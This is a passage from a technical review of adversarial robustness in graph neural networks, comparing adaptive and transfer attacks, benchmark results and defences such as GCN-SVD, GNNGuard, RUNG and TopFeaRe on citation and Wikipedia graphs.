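W_ij = (P_i + P_j) / 2

If δA holds the attacker's changes and LRA is the low-rank approximation, the attack uses

LRA(A + δA) ≈ LRA(A) + δA ⊙ W

which gives a usable gradient for every possible edge.

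Suppose a graph contains two papers that each have 25 neighbours with no other links. If the filter keeps the four strongest patterns and all four come from these two clusters, P is 1 for each central paper and 0.04 for each neighbour. A false link between the two central papers has W = 1 and survives in full, while a false link between two of the neighbours almost disappears. The link between the central papers can also do a lot of damage, because a two-layer network carries its effect to all 50 neighbours.

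The real attack exploited the same weakness. The nodes whose edges it changed had an average degree of 19.9, compared with 2.0 in the attack on an undefended GCN. Poisoning 2.5% of the edges (about 127 changes) cut GCN-SVD's accuracy on Cora to 24%. Changing 5% of the edges after training cut it to 9%, below the roughly 14% expected from guessing at random among seven classes. In a later test by Hou and colleagues, an undefended GCN kept 75.3% accuracy under an adaptive evasion attack that changed 5% of the edges.

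A defender might notice these changes to well-connected nodes, as Entezari and colleagues argued for LowBlow, but would need to know what the graph looked like before the attack. The test used rank 50, whereas Entezari and colleagues got their best results with rank 10. The exact figures might differ at rank 10, but a filter that keeps fewer patterns would probably still favour links between well-connected nodes.

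### Which defences still helped

To avoid relying on a single attack budget, Mujkanovic and colleagues plotted accuracy against budget and measured the area between that curve and the accuracy of a network that ignores the edges. They stopped where the two crossed, because beyond that point the defender would do better to ignore the edges. The score is 0 if a defence does no better than ignoring the edges, and would be 1 if its accuracy were perfect.

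The table gives this score for global attacks on Cora. The attacker computed the transfer attacks against an undefended GCN.

| Type | Defence | Poisoning, transfer | Poisoning, adaptive | Evasion, transfer | Evasion, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | GCN | – | 0.12 | – | 0.21 |
| Graph | GCN-Jaccard | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Graph | GCN-SVD | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Graph | Pro-GNN | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.21 |
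| Architecture | GNNGuard | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.39 | 0.15 |
| Architecture | RGCN | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| Architecture | Soft-Median GDC | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| Training | GRAND | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.23 |

Every defence looks better than the GCN under transfer attacks, but only Soft-Median GDC is clearly better under adaptive evasion attacks. Under adaptive poisoning, GRAND scores only 0.01 higher than the GCN.

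Across all four settings, adaptive attacks lowered the area scores by a relative 40% on average, which is not the same as losing 40 percentage points of accuracy.

The two families lost about the same amount when the attacks were adaptive rather than transferred. Under evasion, the graph-editing defences lost 0.15 on average and the architectures 0.14. Under poisoning, both lost about 0.09. The architectures scored higher under adaptive evasion, mainly because GCN-SVD, a graph-editing defence, did so badly.

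Whether a defence uses a fixed rule to suppress edges explains the losses better. The three that do, GCN-Jaccard, GCN-SVD and GNNGuard, lost 0.21 on average under evasion, compared with 0.09 for the other four. All three also finished below the undefended GCN.

Hou and colleagues ran adaptive evasion tests on six of the seven defences. The table gives accuracy in percent. In the last column, the attacker could make half as many changes as the target had neighbours.

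| Type | Model | Clean | 5% of edges | 20% of edges | Targets, 50% of degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | GCN | 85.0 | 75.3 | 60.9 | 12.0 |
| Graph | GCN-Jaccard | 83.7 | 73.9 | 60.0 | 17.3 |
| Graph | Pro-GNN | 85.6 | 76.5 | 63.0 | 21.3 |
| Architecture | GNNGuard | 83.1 | 74.6 | 63.1 | 30.7 |
| Architecture | RGCN | 85.7 | 75.0 | 59.8 | 18.0 |
| Architecture | Soft-Median | 85.0 | 78.6 | 69.5 | 62.7 |
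| Training | GRAND | 86.1 | 76.2 | 61.6 | 18.7 |

Soft-Median beats the GCN by 3.3 points when the attacker changes 5% of edges and by 8.6 points at 20%. No other defence beats the GCN by more than 2.2 points at either budget. At 20%, Soft-Median is the only defence that beats a network without edges, which scores 65.0%. In attacks on single targets, its lead is very large and GNNGuard also beats the GCN, but these figures have standard deviations of up to 13 points.

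The results also depend on the graph. Mujkanovic and colleagues found that GRAND did well on Citeseer but less well on Cora. They also tried a version of GCN-Jaccard that uses cosine similarity on OGB-arXiv, a much larger graph. This defence seemed to help against a transfer attack but did slightly worse than a GCN against an adaptive one. The test used a single random seed, but it suggests that similarity filters fail on large graphs as well as small ones.

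The 2022 test showed no trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness, and more accurate models were usually more robust. This is partly because robustness was measured as the area under a curve, and a model with higher clean accuracy starts at a higher point on the curve, which increases the area.

The comparison may still overstate how robust the defences are relative to the GCN. Researchers had spent years improving attacks on the GCN, whereas most of these defences were facing their first serious adaptive attack, so a better attack could lower their scores further.

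### A minimum test for new defences

Mujkanovic and colleagues published the attacked graphs so that others could test new defences on them. *GPromptShield* (2026) uses the collection to test a defence for another way of adapting GNNs, and reports that it contains about 2,700 graphs. The graphs cover Citeseer and Cora-ML, five data splits, and attack budgets from 0% to 15%.

If any of these graphs removes a new defence's advantage, the defence is not robust in the worst case, and no new attack is needed to show it. Passing the test is much weaker evidence, because a defence may still fail against an attack designed for it. Without the graphs made for GCN-SVD, for example, its lowest evasion score would be 0.25, better than the GCN's 0.21. Only the attack designed for GCN-SVD lowers its score to 0.02. That attack barely affects the other models, which all score between 0.48 and 0.55 on its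 graphs.

### Attackers who do not know the defence

A common objection is that real attackers rarely know which defence they face. Ngo and colleagues design their benchmark for a setting where neither attacker nor defender knows the other's model or strategy, so it excludes attacks built to circumvent a particular defence. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) also questions whether attackers can rewrite arbitrary edges, and treats robustness as a central concern in some applications and mostly theoretical in others.

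The objection is fair about typical damage. A filter that fails in the worst case may still protect a bank from unsophisticated fraudsters. However, an attacker who doesn't know the defence can do most of the damage of an adaptive poisoning attack by computing the poisoned graph against a well-chosen stand-in model. GNNGuard scored 0.26 on graphs computed against a GCN but only 0.15 on those computed against Pro-GNN, not far above its 0.10 under the adaptive attack. The Pro-GNN graphs harmed Soft-Median GDC as much as the graphs designed for it.

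Knowledge of the defence matters more for evasion. The best transfer attack left GNNGuard with 0.36, while the adaptive attack left it with 0.15. A defender who relies on secrecy would have to keep the defence secret for as long as the system is in use. Half an hour was enough to break GCN-Jaccard once its rule was known.

### Adaptive tests since 2022

Some later researchers have tested their own defences adaptively, including Lee and Park with GPR-GAE and Xue and colleagues with ProGAP.

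*RGDM* (2026) generates synthetic graph structures and adds them to the training graph of another model, SG-GSR. In its adaptive test, Metattack changes 25% of the edges after this step, so the generated structures cannot dilute the attack. RGDM still improved on SG-GSR alone on every dataset (p < 0.05). *RGDM* limits this claim to the attacks it tested, with 25% of the edges changed. Because the test attacks the finished graph, it also doesn't show whether someone who can alter only the original graph could influence what the generator produces.

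*PEANUT* (2026) injects new nodes instead of changing links between existing ones. In its test against Jaccard filtering on Cora, the injected nodes had features sampled from the real graph, which makes them harder to distinguish from real nodes by similarity. SVD filtering also failed to remove the injected nodes, and accuracy dropped much further when the filter kept very few patterns.

*Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers* (2024) extended adaptive attacks to five graph transformers, architectures that can exchange information between nodes that share no edge. Small changes to the graph sometimes hurt these models more than they hurt ordinary GNNs. Training on the attacks made the transformers considerably more robust, so adaptive attacks can also help to build defences.

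### What an adaptive attacker could do to node removal

None of the seven defences tested deletes nodes, so what follows is inference. With SHERD, the model is still an ordinary GCN, so existing attacks can target it. Wang's fragility scores give an attacker two more options.

One option for the attacker is to keep the target's score low enough to escape removal. The cut-off depends on rank, so the attacker can also save the target by raising other nodes' scores. If the defence removes 124 papers and the target ranks 120th, moving five decoys above it would drop it to 125th, and it would stay in the graph with its forged links.

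The attacker's other option is to get the victim removed. Under SHERD, a removed node gets no prediction, but the attacker would have to tamper with the graph before the defender chooses which nodes to delete. Under Wang's defence, a vote labels the removed victim, and the attacker could win it by forging enough links to robust nodes of another class. The attacker would not have to make the network misclassify the victim.

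A test that scores only the remaining nodes would miss an attack that causes the defence to remove the victim node, because the victim would not be scored. An adaptive evaluation of node removal should therefore score every original node and count a missing prediction as an error.

It may also be hard to identify the susceptible nodes in advance. Mujkanovic and colleagues found that strong global attacks caused errors at about the same rate among nodes of every degree, although poorly connected nodes are often thought to be easier targets. In a local attack, the number of changes needed was roughly proportional to the target's degree. The set of susceptible nodes therefore depends on the attacker's aim and budget, which a defender who deletes nodes before the attack has to guess.

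## The 2026 re-test on six graphs

The 2022 test covered two small citation graphs. In May 2026, Ngo and colleagues published a broader comparison, testing nine defences on up to five graphs and undefended networks on a sixth. They argue that earlier results are hard to compare because each paper used its own data splits, model settings and target nodes.

### How the benchmark works

Ngo and colleagues report 453,461 training runs, 354,501 of them to choose the models' settings. On every graph except the largest, they made five random splits, with 10% of the nodes for training, 10% for validation and 80% for testing. They tuned each model on each split by its accuracy on the clean validation nodes, then ran the test three times.

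Each run attacked 50 test nodes that the model had classified correctly, one at a time, by changing between one and five edges. Ten had the highest degree, ten the lowest degree, ten the largest margin between the correct class and the runner-up, and ten the smallest margin, and the last ten were chosen at random. A typical misclassification rate covers 15 runs, or 750 attacked nodes.

Cora, Citeseer and PubMed are the homophilous graphs. Chameleon and Squirrel, two networks of linked Wikipedia pages, are heterophilous. The sixth graph is OGB-arXiv.

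Six of the seven attacks are optimised: Nettack, FGA, PGD, PR-BCD, SGA and GOttack. They compute their changes against an undefended stand-in model. SGA saves time by searching only a small part of the graph around the target, and GOttack considers only nodes in certain structural positions. The seventh attack, L¹D-RND, is a simple baseline that Ngo and colleagues devised.

The abstract mentions eight defences, but the results cover nine:

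- GCN-Jaccard and GARNET edit the graph. GARNET rebuilds it from its strongest patterns and then prunes edges.
- GNNGuard, RGCN, ElasticGNN and RUNG change the architecture. (The benchmark calls RGCN "RobustGCN".)
- GRAND, GCORN and NoisyGNN change the training. GCORN constrains the weight matrices so that small changes in the input have limited effect, and NoisyGNN adds random noise.

### One changed edge per target

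The table gives misclassification rates in percent, averaged over the seven attacks, when the attacker changes one edge. The first number in each cell is for evasion and the second is for poisoning. The GCN row is calculated from the individual attack results.

| Type | Model | Cora | Citeseer | PubMed | Squirrel | Chameleon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | GCN | 26.7 / 29.4 | 25.4 / 29.9 | 30.6 / 30.3 | 38.9 / 41.6 | 36.9 / 43.8 |
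| Graph | GCN-Jaccard | 20.8 / 24.0 | 19.6 / 26.7 | 28.5 / 29.0 | – | – |
| Graph | GARNET | 18.9 / 20.5 | 20.0 / 21.5 | 16.0 / 16.5 | 13.0 / 21.9 | 13.7 / 26.1 |
| Architecture | GNNGuard | 7.4 / 8.2 | 3.9 / 4.5 | 3.8 / 5.1 | 31.4 / 31.4 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| Architecture | RGCN | 26.8 / 30.2 | 22.0 / 27.2 | 31.4 / 31.2 | 26.3 / 33.7 | 25.0 / 31.6 |
| Architecture | ElasticGNN | 22.5 / 25.7 | 21.3 / 27.3 | 22.2 / 21.2 | 15.6 / 25.1 | 13.0 / 22.9 |
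| Architecture | RUNG | 18.6 / 18.8 | 18.6 / 19.0 | – | 1.7 / 13.6 | 1.3 / 12.3 |
| Training | GRAND | 16.3 / 20.8 | 20.5 / 23.5 | 20.4 / 20.6 | 4.4 / 9.5 | 2.3 / 4.8 |
| Training | GCORN | 22.3 / 22.7 | 19.5 / 20.0 | – | 18.1 / 19.9 | 15.3 / 16.5 |
| Training | NoisyGNN | 23.7 / 26.1 | 27.0 / 29.5 | 16.1 / 16.0 | 57.4 / 61.8 | 45.9 / 49.8 |

GNNGuard performs best by a wide margin on the three homophilous graphs, averaging 5.01% under evasion and 5.92% under poisoning, compared with 27.6% and 29.9% for the undefended GCN. GNNGuard's average over both settings rises to 17.61% with five changed edges per target.

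RGCN is the weakest defence on these graphs and gives almost no protection. Ngo and colleagues report an average of 28.76% over both settings (the cells in the table average 28.1%), compared with 28.7% for the undefended GCN. With five changed edges, RGCN reaches 55.57%.

Excluding GNNGuard, neither family is clearly better. On Cora and Citeseer, GARNET averages 19.5% under evasion and 21.0% under poisoning, while RUNG averages 18.6% and 18.9%.

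It is more surprising that GCN-Jaccard's rate under evasion on Cora is nearly three times GNNGuard's, since both are similarity filters. Tuning may partly explain the gap. Choosing settings by clean accuracy tends to favour a mild filter, because genuine edges help on a clean graph. Ngo and colleagues tried 48 settings for GNNGuard, but these varied only general features such as the number of layers and the learning rate, so tuning could not loosen its filter. Mujkanovic and colleagues instead tuned the defences for robustness, which is fairer to a defence with an adjustable strength.

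In Ngo and colleagues' results for the homophilous graphs, all nine defences have a higher average rate under poisoning than under evasion. This suggests that poisoning is harder to defend against, although they write that it is generally easier.

Small differences between models mean little because the benchmark chooses targets separately for each model, using the nodes that model classified correctly and its margins. Two models with the same rate may therefore have been tested on quite different nodes.

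### A simple attack that beats GRAND

L¹D-RND uses no gradients and no stand-in model. It decides at random whether to add or remove an edge. To add one, it randomly samples nodes not linked to the target and picks the one with the highest degree. To remove one, it samples the target's neighbours and cuts the edge to the one with the largest feature values, counting both its own features and those of nearby nodes.

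Against an undefended GCN on Cora, L¹D-RND is the weakest attack, with a rate of 13.2% for one edge. Against defended models on the homophilous graphs, it is the strongest attack in 19 of 45 evasion settings and 18 of 45 poisoning settings. Ngo and colleagues suggest that its changes differ from those that defences are designed to counter, and that links to high-degree nodes are especially disruptive.

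GRAND's robustness depends heavily on the attack. On Cora, with one edge changed after training, it misclassifies 12% to 14% of targets under the six optimised attacks but 34.1% under L¹D-RND. With two edges changed, L¹D-RND raises that to 63.5%, more than the strongest attack achieves against an undefended GCN (53.9%). The main text still ranks GRAND as the second-best defence on homophilous graphs because it averages over all the attacks.

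The worst of the seven attacks matters more to a defender than their average, because an attacker can try several. When an attacker changes five edges after training on Cora, the strongest attack causes GNNGuard to misclassify 25.1% of targets, RUNG 42.7%, GCN-Jaccard 56.3% and GRAND 72.0%. GNNGuard still ranks first by this measure, but GRAND falls well behind GCN-Jaccard, the graph-editing filter.

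### Why GNNGuard scored zero on Chameleon

GNNGuard pruned every edge of Chameleon, and its misclassification rate on that graph was exactly zero under all seven attacks, at every budget, for both evasion and poisoning.

With no edges left, the network classifies each page from that page's own features. An attacker can't change the result by adding or removing edges, because the filter deletes every edge anyway, so every target stays correctly classified.

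A useless classifier that assigns every page to the same class could get the same score. Its predictions would never change, whatever the pages' features or links, and its misclassification rate would be zero. Chameleon has five classes, so if they were equally large, this classifier would be right 20% of the time. That is enough to fill the list of targets, which requires only 50 correct classifications among about 1,820 test pages, or less than 3%.

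Higher clean accuracy can be worth more than a perfect misclassification rate. In an invented example with 1,000 test pages, one network classifies 450 pages correctly and ignores the edges, so no edge attack can affect its results. Another uses the edges and classifies 650 correctly, but an attack on any one of those pages has a 30% chance of success. Even if someone attacked all 650, the second network would still classify about 455 correctly, slightly more than the first, which has a perfect misclassification rate.

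GNNGuard's results on Squirrel are also strange. Under five of the attacks, it misclassifies about 35% of the targets, whether the attack changes one edge or five and whether it happens before or after training. The standard deviation for these five attacks is about 28 points. The rate also stays at 18.80% under Nettack and 22.13% under GOttack. A defence that is vulnerable to false edges should do worse as their number grows, so these figures probably don't measure the effect of the edges.

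On PubMed, NoisyGNN also has a rate of 0.00% under FGA and PGD at every budget, but between 18% and 31% under the other attacks with a budget of one edge. The zeros look more like a failed test than a perfect defence. Without the two zeros, NoisyGNN's average under evasion would be 22.5% instead of 16.1%.

### RUNG on Squirrel and Chameleon

Ngo and colleagues name RUNG as the best defence on the heterophilous graphs. With one edge changed after training, no attack makes RUNG misclassify more than 2.7% of targets on Squirrel or 2.3% on Chameleon. The strongest attacks on an undefended GCN reach 69.9% and 62.4%, respectively. Even with five edges changed, RUNG's highest misclassification rate is 5.6%.

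The same caution applies to these figures as to GNNGuard's zero. RUNG's distance threshold may cut most edges on a graph where most neighbours belong to other classes. The misclassification rates do not show whether a network uses the links safely or hardly uses them.

The paper's main text treats RUNG's misclassification rate of about 2% as a success, but the appendix describes the drop from 18.63% on homophilous graphs to 1.47% on heterophilous ones as a sign that RUNG becomes unstable. The appendix also describes GRAND's drop from 19.05% to 3.33% as a sharp deterioration. A lower misclassification rate is better for the defender, so a drop alone cannot show that a defence has failed. It could accompany a failure if clean accuracy had also dropped.

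Poisoning raises RUNG's average to 13.6% on Squirrel and 12.3% on Chameleon. Some of this may come from retraining rather than the false edges. Under Nettack on Squirrel, RUNG's rate barely rises with more edges, from 6.5% with one to 6.8% with five. A network retrained on a slightly different graph can classify close cases differently, and the benchmark deliberately includes the ten closest. Retraining on a graph with a few harmless changes would show how many predictions change without an attack.

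The choice of attack matters even more on the heterophilous graphs. Nettack is the strongest attack on undefended networks on the homophilous graphs, with an average rank of 1.64 out of seven, but its average rank on the heterophilous graphs is 5.48. With a budget of one edge on Squirrel, Nettack makes a GCN misclassify 1.9% of target nodes, compared with 62.4% for FGA. Testing only with Nettack would therefore suggest that a plain GCN needs no defence on Squirrel.

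A rate of 60% or 70% from one edge is surprising on Squirrel, which has about 42 edges per page, because one false neighbour among dozens should have little effect on a plain average. But the tuning allowed the GCN to sum its neighbours' representations or take their maximum, and a single extreme neighbour can determine the maximum. This may explain the high rate, though Ngo and colleagues do not test it.

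### Attacks that know the defence

The benchmark leaves out attacks designed to get around each defence, so GNNGuard's 5% was measured against attackers who were unaware of it. In the 2022 adaptive tests, GNNGuard scored below an undefended GCN against global attacks.

Ngo and colleagues ran one adaptive attack, a version of PR-BCD that optimises directly against the defended model, but only against RGCN and ElasticGNN. They found that its results differed marginally from those of the ordinary version, which is computed against a plain GCN. On Cora, however, the adaptive version was often the weaker attack. With two edges changed after training, it caused RGCN to misclassify 49.3% of the targets, compared with 58.0% for the ordinary version.

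An attacker who knows the defence can still use the changes computed without that knowledge, so a good adaptive attack should do at least as well as one designed without it. The lower figure suggests that the search against RGCN worked poorly, and is not evidence that knowing the defence is of little use.

### Nodes with few neighbours

The misclassification rate depends heavily on how many neighbours a node has. The next table gives average rates for four undefended networks under Nettack, FGA and PR-BCD, which changed the graph after training.

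| Neighbours | Cora | Citeseer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 84% |
| 2 | 84% | 83% |
| 3 | 79% | 71% |
| 5 | 61% | 47% |
| 8 | 50% | 26% |
| 12 | 47% | 19% |
| 15 | 18% | 1% |

The decline is somewhat uneven. On Cora, the rate falls to 29% for papers with nine neighbours and then rises to 47% for those with twelve, but the standard deviations in that range are between 27 and 47 points.

Part of the pattern comes from the budget. The attacker can change at most five edges, whatever the target's degree. Five false neighbours outnumber the true ones when a paper has only one, but not when it has fifteen.

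Removing the nodes most vulnerable to these attacks would mostly delete papers with one or two links. Those papers contribute few messages, so the rest of the graph might lose little information, but their neighbours would lose links. If the method deletes two of a paper's three neighbours, that paper is left with one. On Citeseer, the average rate is 71% for papers with three neighbours and 84% for papers with one, so the deletion may create new susceptible nodes.

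Ngo and colleagues suggest that future defences should prioritise protecting low-degree nodes. Deleting those nodes does the opposite, unless the defender classifies them afterwards, as in Wang's method.

Degree also matters when choosing targets. The usual selection, from Zügner and colleagues, is ten nodes with a large margin, ten with a small margin and twenty chosen at random. Adding nodes chosen by degree lowered the misclassification rate by 9.8 percentage points on average. The drop was about 7 points on Cora and Citeseer and 15 on PubMed, and it reached 26 points for PR-BCD against a GCN on PubMed.

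Ngo and colleagues conclude that the older selection exaggerates how fragile GNNs are. But their own selection takes a fifth of its targets from the ten best-connected nodes in the test set, while the average paper in Cora has only about four links. Neither selection estimates the risk for a typical paper. Reporting the rate separately for each range of degrees would avoid the problem.

Tuning the models changes the results too, by an average of 5.2 points in either direction. For example, tuning made GIN about 15 points more vulnerable to SGA poisoning on Cora and Citeseer. Comparing a tuned defence with an untuned baseline could easily produce a gap of that size even if the two were equally robust.

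### What could not run

Ngo and colleagues stopped any tuning or attack that took more than 120 hours on a single split. They ran no defences on OGB-arXiv, so the benchmark does not show how either family of defences performs on a graph of that size.

Only a GCN and GraphSAGE, both undefended, completed the tests on OGB-arXiv, and only against three attacks on a single data split. SGA was the strongest attack. The GCN misclassified 36.7% of targets when SGA changed one edge after training, and 58.7% when it changed five. The corresponding rates for PR-BCD were 23.3% and 39.3%. FGA and PGD ran out of memory, and FGA would have needed more than 100 GB. Nettack needed about 21 minutes per target to change a single edge, or more than 17 hours for a set of 50 targets.

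Two defences, RUNG and GCORN, exceeded the limit even on PubMed. Training RUNG once on PubMed took about 71 minutes, while GNNGuard took just over four seconds. A poisoning test retrains the model for every target, so testing RUNG on 50 targets takes about 59 hours for one attack at one budget. The benchmark repeats this three times per split.

RUNG can handle larger graphs, since Hou and colleagues ran it on OGB-arXiv. The difficulty comes partly from a protocol that retrains the network thousands of times. A defender would train it far less often, but the difference between four seconds and 71 minutes would still matter to anyone comparing several settings on a graph of PubMed's size.

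## Cleaning or shrinking the graph and then using a robust network

A defender could clean the graph and then classify its nodes with a robust architecture. Suppose an attacker links node *t* in the toy example to three false neighbours at −2. Taking the median without filtering fails (−0.90). Filtering also fails if it removes only one of the three false edges and a plain average follows (−0.44). Taking the median after that same filtering succeeds (+0.20).

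Filtering first can also make the median less robust. With two false neighbours, the median is +0.20 without a filter. If a filter misses both of them and wrongly deletes the edge to the +1.0 neighbour, the median falls to −0.90 and the prediction flips.

Fan and colleagues note that researchers have mostly developed the two kinds of defence separately. Lee and Park attached GPR-GAE to four classifiers, none of which was a robust architecture. Fan and colleagues did test their purifier, TopFeaRe, with robust architectures.

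### How TopFeaRe decides what to delete

Fan and colleagues object that earlier filters rely on preset thresholds. They look instead for a stable equilibrium, a state to which a system returns after a disturbance, and treat an attack as the disturbance. Two numbers describe the whole graph: r for its links and q for its features. In the simplest case, they change as follows:

dr/dt = −M r + γ_r q / (1 + γ_r q)

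dq/dt = −C q + γ_q r / (1 + γ_q r)

M is an average of the nodes' degrees, C is an average of the feature differences between neighbours, and γ_r and γ_q measure how strongly links and features affect each other. Setting both rates to zero gives

q = (γ_r γ_q − M C) / (C γ_r (M + γ_q))

With M = C = 1 and γ_r = γ_q = 3, both r and q settle at 2/3. The paper's printed solution has different signs and would make q negative, even though q is an average of positive quantities.

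This matters little in practice, because the deletion procedure never computes r or q. It works like this:

1. Score each pair of nodes by 0.3 × J + 0.7 × C′, where J is the overlap between the sets of nodes within two steps of each, and C′ is the cosine similarity of their features.
2. Delete the edge with the lowest score.
3. Restore the edge if its deletion lowers a measure of connection strength at either end.
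4. Repeat until the list of edges has shrunk to a share α of its original length.

Step 3 uses one measure for links and one for features. For a node with K neighbours, the link measure adds up K terms of 1/K, so it is 1 unless the node loses its last neighbour. The feature measure is K/F, where F is the sum of the node's feature differences from its neighbours. If those differences are 1, 1 and 4, the measure is 3/6 = 0.5. Deleting the edge to the most dissimilar neighbour raises it to 2/2 = 1, so the edge stays deleted. Deleting either of the other edges lowers it to 2/5 = 0.4, so that edge is restored. In effect, the check restores edges to neighbours that are more similar to the node than its average neighbour is.

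The number of deletions therefore depends mainly on α, which is itself a preset threshold. Fan and colleagues chose the best of six values between 0.75 and 0.99, which correspond to deleting roughly 25% to 1% of the edges. They do not say whether they chose α separately for each attack strength. If they did, a defender would need to know the attack's strength to get the same results.

### TopFeaRe with ordinary and robust networks

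Fan and colleagues trained four networks on attacked graphs, with and without TopFeaRe. Two of them, GCN and GAT, are ordinary GNNs. The other two, HANG and Mid-GCN, are designed to be robust. HANG models message passing on the physics of energy-conserving systems, and Mid-GCN emphasises signals that vary moderately between neighbours. Fan and colleagues also cite RGCN as a robust design but did not test it.

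The table gives accuracy in percent after Metattack changed 25% of the edges, first without TopFeaRe and then with it.

| Graph | GCN | GAT | HANG | Mid-GCN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 44.0 / 75.2 | 61.8 / 77.0 | 69.5 / 76.7 | 74.4 / 74.7 |
| Cora-ML | 56.7 / 79.2 | 61.7 / 77.3 | 77.4 / 79.7 | 74.2 / 74.2 |
| Citeseer | 45.6 / 66.5 | 59.6 / 69.3 | 66.8 / 70.9 | 63.1 / 63.5 |
| Amazon Photo | 61.1 / 68.5 | 58.1 / 76.1 | 89.9 / 90.5 | 46.8 / 47.6 |

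TopFeaRe helps every network at least slightly, but a combined defense is more usefully compared with the better of its two parts. On Cora, TopFeaRe with a GCN reaches 75.2%, HANG alone reaches 69.5%, and TopFeaRe with HANG reaches 76.7%, a gain of 1.5 points over the better part. The gain is 0.5 points on Cora-ML, 0.6 on Amazon Photo and 4.2 on Citeseer. Only the Citeseer gain is clearly larger than the variation between runs.

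Choosing a robust network can even lower accuracy. Mid-GCN with TopFeaRe is less accurate than a plain GCN with TopFeaRe on all four graphs, by five points on Cora-ML. Once TopFeaRe has cleaned Cora, the GAT, which has no special protection, does slightly better than HANG.

TopFeaRe loses almost no accuracy on clean graphs. Across these 16 combinations, the change ranged from a loss of 0.1 points to a gain of 1.8. The paper also reports gains on PubMed, but those figures are unreliable because it prints the same six accuracies for the GCN and Mid-GCN on PubMed as for Mid-GCN on Cora-ML.

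When used to clean the graph for a plain GCN, TopFeaRe scored 79.2% on Cora-ML under the same attack, compared with 62.8% for GCN-SVD and 59.2% for GCN-Jaccard, which are both fixed filters. At the same budget, its lead over the better filter was only 1.8 points under PGD and 3.3 points under DICE. The filters may also have been unusually weak in this test, since GCN-Jaccard scored 44.5% on PubMed under Metattack, whereas Jia and colleagues reported 84.2% for the same filter at the same budget.

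TopFeaRe seems to work better when it uses both links and features. At a 25% budget on Cora-ML, it scored 63.1% with features alone, 64.2% with links alone and 79.2% with both.

The Nettack test provides little evidence about robustness. On Citeseer, five changes per target lowered the undefended GCN's accuracy only from 83.4% to 83.0%, probably because all the targets had more than ten neighbours. TopFeaRe's lead was 2.7 points before the attack and 1.9 after.

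Fan and colleagues state that running time grows linearly with the number of edges, and plot running times for versions of Citeseer of different sizes. But the method as described scores every pair of nodes. PubMed has 44,325 edges and about 194 million pairs, so the linear estimate can hold only if the code scores only linked pairs.

### Deleting edges or merging nodes before training

Researchers also shrink graphs to make training faster, and this can weaken or strengthen an attack. In 2024, *On the Adversarial Robustness of Graph Neural Networks with Graph Reduction* tested four ways of deleting edges and six ways of merging nodes. In the main comparison, each method reduced the number of edges or nodes to 32.5% of the original. The networks trained on the reduced graph but made their predictions on the full attacked graph.

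The deletion methods differ in which edges they keep. One chooses edges at random. Local degree keeps each node's links to its best-connected neighbours, while local similarity and SCAN favour links between nodes that share many neighbours. The merging methods replace a group of nodes with a single supernode. Its features are the weighted average of the group's features, and its label is the most common one in the group.

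The next table shows percentage accuracy on PubMed after Metattack changed 5% of the edges. MedianGCN replaces the average over neighbours with a median. The last column shows results for heavy-edge matching, the merging method that did worst.

| Network | Clean, full graph | Attacked, full graph | Random deletion | Local degree | Local similarity | SCAN | Merged nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
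| GCN | 86.2 | 78.1 | 85.8 | 86.3 | 79.8 | 64.2 | 45.3 |
| GNNGuard | 84.7 | 84.7 | 84.5 | 84.8 | 84.6 | 84.7 | 48.0 |
| RGCN | 85.5 | 81.8 | 85.2 | 85.2 | 81.3 | 80.7 | – |
| MedianGCN | 84.4 | 79.4 | 84.0 | 84.1 | 78.1 | 67.0 | 46.9 |

Random deletion almost completely restored the GCN's performance. The study attributes this to the removal of most of the false edges, about 60% or more on CS, a graph of 18,333 nodes. But keeping a random 32.5% of all edges removes about 67.5% of both the false and the genuine edges, so the share of false edges stays the same. Metattack's changes may do their damage in combination, so deleting most of them could break the attack. The GCN may also learn to rely more on each node's own features when it trains on a sparser graph.

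Deletion did not help against PGD. The GCN's accuracy on PubMed under this attack was 81.3% before deletion and between 81.2% and 81.5% after it. A GCN trained on the clean graph also scored only 81.4% on the graph that PGD had changed. PGD's changes therefore lower accuracy when the network makes its predictions, and by then all the false edges are back in the graph. Metattack works mainly through training, since a GCN trained on the clean graph scored 86.7% on the graph that Metattack had changed.

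This limit applies to methods that reduce the graph only for training, not to deletion in general. TopFeaRe's output replaces the attacked graph for both training and prediction, so its deletions can help at both stages.

The study also trained GCNs on reduced clean graphs and then attacked them by injecting nodes or altering features. It concludes that reduction made little difference. This is true of edge deletion in most cases, but merging had mixed effects. When features were altered, merging raised accuracy on PubMed from 62.3% to between 66.4% and 68.2% but lowered it slightly on CS.

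### Why merging can make an attack worse

If a merging method combines *t*, which has a score of +0.2, with a false neighbour that has a score of −2, the supernode has a score of −0.9. The merge also removes the edge between them, so a later defence has no edge to delete.

This is roughly what happened on PubMed, where the merging methods absorbed more than 80% of Metattack's false edges into supernodes. GNNGuard lost no accuracy to the attack on the full graph, but heavy-edge matching cut its accuracy from 84.7% to 48.0%. Merging alone does not explain this drop, since a GCN trained after the same merging still scored 82.4% when the much weaker attack DICE had changed the graph.

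With one of the other merging methods, Metattack also raised the share of PubMed nodes whose label differed from their supernode's, from 42.5% on the clean graph to 53.0%.

*On the Adversarial Robustness of Graph Neural Networks with Graph Reduction* concludes that merging amplifies poisoning attacks, but the effect at this level of reduction depends on the graph. Under Metattack, all six merging methods raised the GCN's accuracy on CS, from 82.3% to between 83.6% and 85.3%, and also raised it on Cora. Accuracy generally fell sharply when merging left fewer than about 30% of the nodes.

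RGCN has no results for merged graphs because the version tested needs the same number of nodes in training and testing.

### When a robust network helps after deletion

A robust network adds little if deletion has already stopped the attack. With local degree, the plain GCN reached 86.3% on PubMed under Metattack, more than any of the three robust networks.

A robust network is more useful when deletion goes wrong. SCAN cut the GCN's accuracy from 78.1% to 64.2%, but GNNGuard still scored 84.7% on the same reduced graph and RGCN scored 80.7%. SCAN helped the GCN on Cora and CS, so a defender could easily choose it and then find that it fails on another graph. Some robust networks limit the damage from that mistake, but MedianGCN scored only 67.0%.

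The two defences can also complement each other by acting at different times. Under the PGD attack on PubMed, GNNGuard scored between 83.5% and 84.2% after edge deletion, two to three points more than the GCN, because it also filters edges during prediction. RGCN did no better than the GCN in this test.

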